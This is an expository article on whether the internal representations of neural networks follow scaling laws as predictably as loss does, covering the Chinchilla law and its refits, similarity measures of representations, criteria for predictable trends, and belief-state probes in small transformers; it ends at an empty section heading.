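# Do the Internal Representations of Neural Networks Scale as Predictably as Loss?

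## Scaling laws for loss, and the question about internals

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The best-known laws predict the loss of large language models, which measures how badly a model predicts text. As models and datasets grow, the loss falls along a curve regular enough that developers use it to plan expensive training runs. Between input and prediction, a language model computes long vectors of numbers, and researchers can measure how many directions those vectors use, or what a simple readout can recover from them. It is much less settled whether any such measurement follows a curve as predictable as the one for loss.

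### Next-token prediction and the Chinchilla law

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 30,000 to 50,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Training adjusts the parameters so as to raise the probability of the tokens that actually follow. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss,

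$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the true token a probability of one half incurs 0.69 nats at that position. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens incurs 10.8 nats everywhere.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Liu points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the true next-token distribution, which is a property of the text, and the divergence between that distribution and the model's. Improving the model can reduce only the divergence.

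Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported power laws for this loss in 2020. The form now in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their largest test model was named Chinchilla, and the law goes by the same name:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{c_N}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + L_0.$$

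Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The fit gave $\alpha_N = 0.34$, $\alpha_D = 0.28$, $c_N = 406.4$, $c_D = 410.7$ and $L_0 = 1.69$. The constant $L_0$ estimates the entropy of the text, which is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. The term in $N$ is the extra loss of the best possible network with $N$ parameters, since a finite network cannot represent the ideal predictor. The term in $D$ is the further loss that arises because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample and so does not reach that best network.

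The exponents determine how quickly each term shrinks with scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the size-dependent term by $2^{-0.34}$, or about 0.79, whatever the starting size. Halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as many tokens. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a size term of 0.08, a data term of 0.16 and a total loss of about 1.94 nats. Doubling the parameters on the same data would lower that total by less than one percent.

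Computation, $C$, is the number of single arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. When the network processes a token, each of its $N$ parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, so training on $D$ tokens takes $C \approx 6ND$ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with an itemised count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two agreed to within 10 percent.

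A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a larger model and a longer training run. Compute-optimal training uses the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for a given $C$. Minimising the loss predicted by the law, subject to $6ND = C$, makes both grow as powers of $C$. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents this way as 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens, and their two other methods gave almost exactly one half for each. Parameters and data should therefore grow roughly in step, at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens.

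Chinchilla was trained to test the new advice. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and beat it on a large range of tasks. Developers now often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more tokens than this, because a small model takes little compute to run after training.

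### How well the law holds

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such a law is useful in practice because it lets a developer predict the performance of a very expensive model from cheap ones. The standard historical example is GPT-4. According to Liu, OpenAI's technical report describes a power law that accurately predicted GPT-4's performance after being fitted to models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

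Recent tests of the exact formula have given more mixed results. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to two grids of training runs, its own and the Farseer grid from *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). For held-out runs inside the range of the fit, the average error was below one percent. For runs with both more parameters and more data than any in the fit, it rose to 2.5 percent on the Farseer grid and 5.2 percent on *Skaling*'s own. Those errors are serious by the standards of the field, since doubling Chinchilla's parameters would lower its loss by about one percent.

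The errors had a pattern. The law overestimated the loss in some corners of the grid and underestimated it in others, which is what one would expect if the benefit of extra parameters depends on how much data they see. A sum of separate terms rules such a dependence out. Videau and colleagues restored it with one more exponent:

$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E.$$

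Setting $k = 1$ recovers the Chinchilla law; their fits gave values of $k$ between 0.31 and 0.45. On their own runs, the error at the far corner fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On the Farseer runs, it fell only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. On the original Chinchilla measurements, the best $k$ was close to one, and accuracy improved little.

OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, provides some independent support. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted both formulas to models of up to about one billion parameters, then predicted the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.017 nats for the Chinchilla law and 0.006 for the coupled one, with $k$ again near 0.41. They report that extrapolation works over roughly a factor of ten and that nobody knows whether it holds much further.

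The exponents are less stable than the predictions. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refitted the original Chinchilla runs, using data partly reconstructed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), and obtained a noticeably higher data exponent. Fitting each model size separately gave data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6.

| Fit of the Chinchilla form | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
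|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original runs | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, reconstructed Chinchilla runs | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, OpenEuroLLM runs | 0.28 | 0.25 |

Part of the spread reflects different data and architectures, and part comes from the fitting, including how the fit treats the loss floor $L_0$. The power law is a straight line on log-log axes only after one subtracts the floor, and Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving the floor out changed the exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two. But the floor is hard to estimate. Adding the extra exponent $k$ to the formula lowered the fitted floor on the Farseer runs from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take this to mean that there is no floor, because none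 of their runs is large enough for the loss to level off.

How one counts parameters also matters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three readings of the Chinchilla parameter counts, up to 15 percent apart, that all led to the same advice of about 20 tokens per parameter. But when they added or subtracted a constant of up to about 40 million parameters, the fitted exponent ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Real parameter counts can differ by such a constant, because some studies include the table of token vectors and others leave it out. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced most of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla recommendations by changing only whether the table was counted.

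The law also assumes that training is well tuned. As *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) notes, it offers no prediction for a run with a badly chosen learning rate or batch size. So for well-tuned models of one family, within about a factor of ten of the runs in the fit, the law often predicts loss to within about one percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

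### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models used to derive these laws are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each input token in a table called the embedding. Each position in the text then has a vector, called the hidden state, that passes through a stack of layers. The number of dimensions in the hidden state is the network's *width*, and the number of layers is its *depth*.

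Each layer has two steps. Attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier positions. A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that expands it, commonly to four times the width of the network, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return it to the original width. Each step adds its output to the hidden state. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss depends on the network only through those probabilities.

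In a network of width $m$ and depth $\ell$, each layer has about $4m^2$ attention parameters and $8m^2$ feed-forward parameters, which gives the approximation $N \approx 12m^2\ell$ that Liu uses for large models. A larger $N$ can therefore reflect changes in both width and depth. From the smallest to the largest model in the OpenEuroLLM family, the parameter count rises 36-fold, while the width grows from 384 to 2,048, the depth from 12 to 24, and the inner width of the feed-forward layers from 1,536 to 8,192. If the network's internals change along such a family, the parameter count alone cannot show which of these increases is responsible.

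The numbers that a network computes for an input are its activations, and the vector of activations at a given layer is its representation of that input. One general way to describe many representations at once is through their covariance. Run the network on $n$ tokens, collect the vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$ at one layer, write $\mu$ for their mean, and compute

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

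The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its direction. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. If the width is four, eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 1 mean that the vectors spread evenly over all four directions. Eigenvalues of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same sum, but mean that the vectors lie almost along a single line.

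A spectrum shows how activations vary, but not what the variation represents. To test whether a representation contains a particular variable, researchers use a linear probe. They take inputs for which they know the variable's value $y$, fit a linear function $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ to the activations $h$ while leaving the network unchanged, and measure the error on new inputs. For example, Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, fitted a linear probe to the final-layer activations of small transformers and measured its mean squared error on 1,024 held-out sequences. A low error means that a linear function can recover the variable from the activations, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses it.

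### What the loss leaves open

A loss law predicts a network's loss from its parameter count and the amount of training data, without describing its internals. Many different networks can therefore have the same predicted loss. With the coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues, the law predicts about 1.99 nats both for Gopher and for a model with 10 billion parameters, one twenty-eighth of Gopher's size, trained on about 2.3 trillion tokens. Nothing in the formula implies that the two would represent text in the same way.

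Networks with the same parameter count can differ a lot in shape and still reach nearly the same loss. Liu estimates that the ratio of width to depth can range from about 30 to 180 while the reducible part of the loss stays within 5 percent of its optimum. At constant $N$, going from the low end of that range to the high end makes a network 1.8 times wider and 3.3 times shallower. Liu suggests that the wider network might do better on tasks that need knowledge and the deeper one on tasks that need reasoning, but reports no experiment on this.

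Internal measurements may follow scaling laws of their own. Farrugia-Roberts proposes that the degree and kind of structure inside trained networks vary predictably with scale. If so, a curve fitted to small models would predict properties of a larger model's internals that its loss does not determine.

Alternatively, the internals may change a great deal without following a smooth curve. A structure could appear suddenly at some size, improve for a while and then decay, or vary between two training runs that differ only in their random starting point. The loss could still fall smoothly because it averages over very many predictions, and a sharp change that affects a few of them barely moves the average.

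A clean trend may also come from the measure chosen rather than from what the network learned. The covariance matrix has as many eigenvalues as the layer has dimensions, so a count of the directions in use can grow with width, and it would grow for random vectors as well. A probe on a wider hidden state has more coefficients to fit, and with enough examples it may recover a variable more accurately even if training did not organise the representation around that variable.

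## What would count as a predictable internal trend

An internal observable is any number that researchers compute from a network's weights or activations rather than from its outputs alone. There are a great many of them, and anyone with a few trained models can plot one against size. Some of those plots will look smooth by luck. A trend in an internal observable is comparable to the loss law if it passes six tests:

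1. The observable has the same definition at every model size.
2. Its value departs from its null baseline, which is the value it would take in a random or untrained network of the same size.
3. The fitted formula beats rival formulas over a stated range of sizes.
4. A formula fitted to small models predicts the value for a larger model left out of the fit.
5. The trend recurs across random starting points (seeds), model families and optimizers.
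6. The trend provides information that the loss does not.

The loss is defined the same way at every model size, since its formula doesn't include width or depth. It also has a fixed baseline within a family that shares one vocabulary, because a model that assigns equal probability to every token has the same loss at any size. Internal observables usually have neither a size-independent definition nor a fixed baseline.

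### Definitions and baselines

The same formula can measure different things in models of different sizes. Suppose someone records the covariance spectrum at layer 6 of every model in a family, using 1,000 tokens each time. Layer 6 is halfway up a 12-layer network but only a quarter of the way up a 24-layer one. The fixed token count is also a problem, because a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ tokens has at most $n-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so every network wider than 999 dimensions would appear to use at most 999 directions. Often there are two defensible choices of what to hold fixed, such as layer number or relative depth, and a trend that appears under only one of them is weaker evidence.

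The baseline matters because it can also change with scale. For instance, random vectors overlap less as the width grows, so a fall in the overlap between learned vectors means little unless it is compared with the fall for random ones. An untrained network is often a stricter baseline than random vectors because its architecture already imposes some structure on the activations.

A recent dispute about whether different networks come to represent the world in similar ways depends on both points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn from more data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture and whether they train on text or images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and captions as shadows of the same world.

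Two networks may have different widths, so one cannot compare their vectors directly. Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours instead. Take $n$ images with captions, and run the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model. For item $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ items whose image vectors lie closest to its own, and $N_k^B(i)$ the $k$ items whose caption vectors do. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

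$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

On image–caption pairs from Wikipedia, this score rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. The score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the alignment is strong but obscured by noise, or poor. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did better on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations.

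Other similarity scores had also risen with scale. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that greater width and depth inflate such scores even when the two representations are unrelated.

The effect of width follows from a short calculation. Take two unrelated representations with $d_A$ and $d_B$ independent dimensions of unit variance. The true covariance between any dimension of one and any dimension of the other is zero, but the estimate from $n$ samples has a mean square of $1/(n-1)$. Summing over all pairs of dimensions gives an expected total of

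$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}.$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used similarity score, divides this total by a quantity that grows roughly in proportion to width, leaving a chance score that grows roughly as $d/n$. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues re-examined, $n$ was 1,024 and $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance score could be large. For the neighbour score, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours.

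Adding layers inflates the scores because it gives researchers more comparisons to choose from. They seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the highest score tends to be higher for the deeper pair even if every score is due to chance.

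To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images no longer had their own captions, then repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Many shuffles give a distribution of chance scores. If $\tau$ is the threshold that chance scores exceed about 5 percent of the time, the calibrated score is

$$S_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{S-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

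Suppose a small model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.30, and a wider one scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.44. After calibration, both score 0.29, so the wider model shows no improvement over the small one.

Something close to this happened with the real models. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points can be rotated onto another, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. So more capable models agreed more about which items are close to each other, but the evidence that they agreed about the distances largely disappeared. Gröger and colleagues named the narrower claim, that models agree about which items are close, the Aristotelian Representation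 Hypothesis.

They described the surviving agreement as local because it concerned near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It notes that the earlier comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score that also ignores distances. For each of two models, the method joins all $n$ items into the shortest possible tree. The score is the share of the $n-1$ links that appear in both trees. This score also rose with model capacity after calibration.

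You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the difference between its lengths in the two models grows. On their moderate setting, a 10 percent difference reduces the weight to less than one ten-thousandth. As they required lengths to match more closely, alignment weakened and its rise with capacity flattened, at both the local and the global level. This suggests that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are.

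Measured agreement also depends on the size of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept $k$ at 10 and enlarged the set of items among which the models could find neighbours. For one vision model and one language model, agreement fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The formula was the same, but the ten nearest of 1,024 items are the closest 1 percent and may share only a broad category, whereas the ten nearest of 15 million are a much finer selection. Agreement stayed stable when $k$ was kept at 1 percent of the collection's size. It also stayed stable between two models of the same kind when $k$ stayed small, which suggests that vision and language models really differ in the fine detail.

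Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the local agreement left after calibration is coarse. They also tried newer language models in the original setting and found that the rise in agreement with capability levelled off. The evidence still supports an increase in coarse agreement, measured by neighbours or by links in a tree, over the range of models that the 2024 study covered. This is a real internal trend, but it is much narrower than convergence on one representation.

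### Telling one curve from another

Once an observable has a fixed definition and a baseline, the next problem is which formula describes its trend. Over a short range, very different formulas can fit equally well. Take a power law and a logarithm that start at the same value and meet again at $x = 8$:

| Size $x$ | $10x^{0.3}$ | $10 + 4.165\ln x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 14.6 |
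| 8 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 64 | 34.8 | 27.3 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 38.8 |

The curves differ by at most about 5 percent between $x = 1$ and $x = 8$, but at $x = 1{,}000$ one value is twice the other. If repeated training runs vary by about 5 percent, one run at each size between $x = 1$ and $x = 8$ is not enough to distinguish the curves.

Even an eightfold range is wider than the range of widths in many model families. The width of the OpenEuroLLM models grows only 5.3-fold while their parameter count grows 36-fold. If an observable depends mainly on width, plotting it against parameter count therefore makes the range over which its form has been tested look much wider than it is.

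A straight line on log-log axes is weak evidence of a power law, because other functions can look straight too. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) drew samples from a log-normal distribution and found that they looked reasonably like a power law on such axes over a wide range of sample sizes. With very little data, a power law is hard to rule out. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) describes a test that computes the probability of the observations under each of two candidate distributions, then checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. This test applies to distributions rather than to trends across models, but trends need a similar comparison. A power-law fit means little until someone has also tried fitting a logarithm, a curve with a ceiling and a constant to the same points.

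The formula also needs a stated range, because a real power law can end. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) examined the spectra of image data and embedded text. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, the eigenvalues followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude, then dropped sharply towards zero. The position of the drop depended on the number of samples or the number of input features, whichever was smaller. In the paper's mathematical model of learning, the loss stops falling as a power law once the number of parameters or data points exceeds the number of underlying features in the data.

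Maloney and colleagues add that an approximate power law in the spectrum is enough for their purpose, even if the true form is log-normal. This is reasonable for explaining behaviour inside the observed range, but forecasting the behaviour of a model a hundred times larger requires the right form.

### Predicting a model left out of the fit

The most direct way to choose between forms is to test their predictions on a model left out of the fit. In the worked example, the two curves differ by more than 20 percent at $x = 64$, so a single run there could distinguish them. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues for judging scaling laws this way because the curve that fits the observed points best often isn't the one that extrapolates best. In one of its examples, the candidate exponents ranged from about 0.24 to 0.40, and 0.24 gave the closest fit but a different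 value better predicted the held-out points.

The held-out model has to lie beyond the range of models used to fit the trend. A common alternative is to hold out random runs from the grid, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that each held-out run then has fitted runs on either side of it along every axis. Predicting these runs is nearly interpolation, so success is little evidence that the trend holds for larger models.

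Loss can pass a demanding version of this test, but it can also fail. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data that used at most $3\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, then predicted the loss of five models that used up to 113 times as much compute. The average error was 0.26 percent and the largest was 0.66 percent. By contrast, in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), power laws fitted to two training methods followed the overall trend, but one became inaccurate before a tenfold extrapolation and the other before a thirtyfold one. The predictions were too imprecise to show which method would be better at scale.

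Forecasts become less certain the further they extend beyond the fitted models, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates with synthetic runs. If the power law is correct but its exponent is off by 0.05, the forecast is off by about 12 percent for a model ten times larger than the largest fitted one, and by about 26 percent for a model a hundred times larger. Researchers often measure internal observables at only four or five model sizes, which leaves the exponent poorly determined.

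A small percentage error can be misleading. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94 nats, of which 1.69 is a floor that scale cannot reduce. An error of 1 percent in the total is about 8 percent of the remaining 0.25 nats. Similarly, if an internal observable hardly changes between two model sizes, a forecast of no change will look accurate. A fitted trend should beat that forecast, and its error should be small compared with the change it was meant to predict.

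### Scores with a ceiling

Many internal observables cannot exceed some maximum. The neighbour score and CKA cannot exceed 1, and neither can the accuracy of a linear probe. A rising power law has no maximum, so it can describe such a score only for a while. A score that starts at 0.5 and grows as $x^{0.1}$ looks almost flat at first, gaining 7 percent with each doubling of size, but after ten doublings it reaches 1, and the formula then predicts impossible values. The usual solution is to fit a power law to the shortfall from the ceiling:

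$$S(x) = S_\infty - A x^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $S_\infty$ is the value the score approaches at very large scale, which may be the highest value the definition allows or a lower one.

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) provides an example of each. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Gokce and Schrimpf scored over 600 vision models in two ways. Most of the models were trained under controlled conditions on varying amounts of data from two image collections, ImageNet and EcoSet.

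For neural alignment, they showed a model the same images that monkeys had seen, and fitted a linear function from the model's activations to the recorded responses in four brain areas. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses on images left out of that fit. For behavioural alignment, they compared which objects the model and the primates confused with one another. With $\tilde{C}$ for training compute in units of $10^{13}$ FLOPs, the fitted curves were

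$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,\tilde{C}^{-0.06}, \qquad S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,\tilde{C}^{-0.16}.$$

Under these formulas, raising compute from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs increases behavioural alignment from about 0.19 to 0.39, but neural alignment only from 0.35 to 0.42. Behavioural alignment continues to rise towards a perfect score, but halving the remaining shortfall takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Neural alignment levels off at less than half of the possible score.

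This plateau is fairly consistent across training methods. It also appeared in networks that learned without labels and in a separate set of 94 existing models from public libraries. Its exact height is less certain. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated it as 0.44 when they enlarged only the models, and as 0.46 or 0.48 when they enlarged the dataset. The formula also needed an extra parameter to fit the slow start of two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Training on a collection of scenes gave lower alignment than the curves predicted. Training on millions of handwritten digits would probably not help, since 1.2 million of them hardly changed the score.

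Some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, had neural alignment well above zero before any training. Part of their neural score therefore comes from their architecture, so the raw score overstates what they learned. Behavioural alignment began near zero in every model.

The curves fitted on ImageNet and EcoSet came close to predicting the alignment of models trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k, but Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the fits may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The neural plateau is therefore well supported for the models in the study but more tentative for larger ones.

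### Flat and non-monotonic trends

A quantity that levels off is as predictable as one that rises steadily. Suppose the number of directions in use is 40 percent of the width in every model from 384 to 2,048 dimensions. Extrapolating that flat share gives a forecast of about 3,300 directions at a width of 8,192. A flat trend is uninformative only when something forces it to be flat, for example because the score has already reached its ceiling or because an untrained network would give the same value.

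A predictable curve can also change direction. In double descent, a model's test error falls as scale increases, rises for a while, and then falls again. A single power law can't describe this because it either always rises or always falls. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that smoothly joins several power laws, and reports that it fits and extrapolates such curves.

Each bend adds parameters to the fit, and with enough bends the formula can fit noise. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes choosing the number of bends by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on points left out of its fit. Cross-validation needs more models than most studies of internal observables have. A set of small models also provides little evidence of a turn that happens only in larger ones. A non-monotonic trend counts as predictable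 when a fit made before the turn, or made on one model family, correctly predicts where the turn occurs in models outside the fit.

### Recurrence, and information beyond the loss

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different weights, and an observable may differ more between them than between neighbouring model sizes. If it rises by 4 percent from one size to the next but varies by 5 percent between seeds, a study with one run per size could easily record a decrease. Training with several seeds at each size solves this problem, at least for small models.

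An internal trend should also recur across model families and optimizers. Models in a family usually share their training data, vocabulary and training recipe, so a trend within one family may be a product of that recipe. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, can also affect the trend, since two optimizers may reach similar losses through different weights. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plato to Aristotle* that which kinds of similarity appear reliably between independently trained models depends on the training procedure and the objective. The exponents don't have to be identical, since even the exponents for loss differ between families. An internal trend passes if its form and direction recur and the spread of its exponent is known.

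Finally, an internal trend could pass every other test and still provide no information beyond the loss. If an observable is a function of the loss, anyone who can forecast the loss can forecast the observable too. Comparing models that have the same loss but differ in shape, size or training data tests for this. One such pair is Gopher and the much smaller model that the Chinchilla law predicts would have the same loss. An observable adds information if its own law predicts a difference between two such models and measurement confirms it.

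The alignment between language and vision models shows why the check is necessary. Huh and colleagues plotted this alignment against one minus the bits per byte, and bits per byte is the loss in other units. The more closely the points follow a straight line, the less information alignment adds beyond the loss. They also found that language models with higher alignment did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But models with a lower loss tend to have both higher alignment and better test scores, so the correlation alone doesn't show that alignment improves a forecast. The behavioural scores in the study of vision models have a similar weakness, since they closely tracked accuracy on ordinary image classification. The neural scores flattened while accuracy kept rising, but they too could be a fixed function of accuracy. They would add information only if models with equal accuracy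 had neural scores that differed in some predictable way.

An observable that fails this test may still help to explain the loss. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the data is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as a power law with exponent $\alpha$. The spectrum then helps explain the loss curve, even though it would not improve a forecast made from the curve alone.

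## Belief states in small transformers over long training

Nobody knows exactly what a language model would have to represent to predict ordinary text perfectly. For artificial sequences with simple rules, researchers can work this out, then measure how far a network's activations are from that ideal at each stage of training. Farrugia-Roberts did this with small transformers to investigate the hypothesis that predictable changes in internal structure cause the predictable improvements in behaviour. On this view, the representations and mechanisms that researchers have identified in networks are just the most recognisable part of much more extensive structure. The hypothesis contrasts with theoretical models of scaling that treat a network as something like a lookup table.

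### Hidden Markov models and belief states

The sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a random process that emits a symbol at each step and whose state an observer can't see. This one, called mess3, has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. With the settings Farrugia-Roberts used, at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state has its own preferred symbol. After staying or moving, the process emits its current state's preferred symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

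The best possible prediction of the next symbol requires the probability of each state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities form the belief state. Write them as a row vector $b$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting symbol $x$. When $x$ appears, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

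$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Before any symbol appears, each state has probability one third. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to about 0.97, while A followed by B gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The order matters, since B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

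Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales, because each belief comes from repeatedly applying the same three updates.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern inside a transformer. (The residual stream is the hidden state as it passes through the layers.) They trained a four-layer network to predict mess3 symbols without giving it the states that generated them, then fitted a linear probe from its 64-dimensional final activations to the correct beliefs. The probe's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

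A probe with 64 inputs might produce a convincing pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the probe. The refitted probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20 percent of the unshuffled data also worked on the other 80 percent. The pattern was blurred early in training and sharpened later, and checkpoints with lower loss had lower probe error.

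Good prediction doesn't guarantee that a network encodes beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves a related task perfectly without doing so. The evidence that trained networks encode beliefs linearly comes from experiments.

### Loss and probe error over 10 million steps

Farrugia-Roberts turned these scattered checkpoints into continuous curves. The transformers had four layers, one attention head per layer, a feed-forward inner width of 256 and about 142,000 parameters. Each training step used 64 newly generated sequences of 10 symbols. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 networks with different seeds for 10 million steps and one network for 100 million, compared with the one million steps used by Shai and colleagues.

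The first curve is the excess prediction loss. If $p^*$ is the probability that the ideal Bayesian predictor gives to the true next symbol and $p_n$ is the probability that the network gives it after $n$ steps, then

$$\Delta L(n) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\log p^*(x_m) - \log p_n(x_m)\right],$$

averaged over the $M$ predictions in a fixed batch of 1,024 held-out sequences. This is the ordinary loss minus its floor, which here follows from the known rules of the process and needs no fitting. The second curve is the probe error, the mean squared error of a linear probe for the belief state.

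Over 10 million steps, both curves fell smoothly and roughly as power laws, and the reconstructed fractal became visibly sharper. The measurements begin at the start of training, so the untrained network provides a baseline.

It is less clear whether either curve is a power law. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that each may have several regimes with different exponents, and claims only that scaling is smooth, continually improving and roughly power-law-shaped for about the first 30 million steps. The study doesn't compare a power law with rival formulas.

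Sampling noise makes such a comparison harder for the loss. On the fixed batch of 1,024 sequences, the excess loss sometimes fell slightly below zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show. This can happen by chance in a finite sample, even though no network can beat the ideal predictor on average. Only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of 10 symbols exist, so one could avoid the problem by computing the expected excess loss exactly over all of them, weighting each by its known probability.

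There are so few possible sequences that a run of 10 million steps, which draws 640 million sequences, samples each one more than 10,000 times on average. The network's estimates of the probabilities improve as it sees more samples, but it soon encounters little that is new. Scaling up training here is therefore more like optimising for a very long time on one small problem than like training a language model on a growing collection of text.

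### The dip and the plateau

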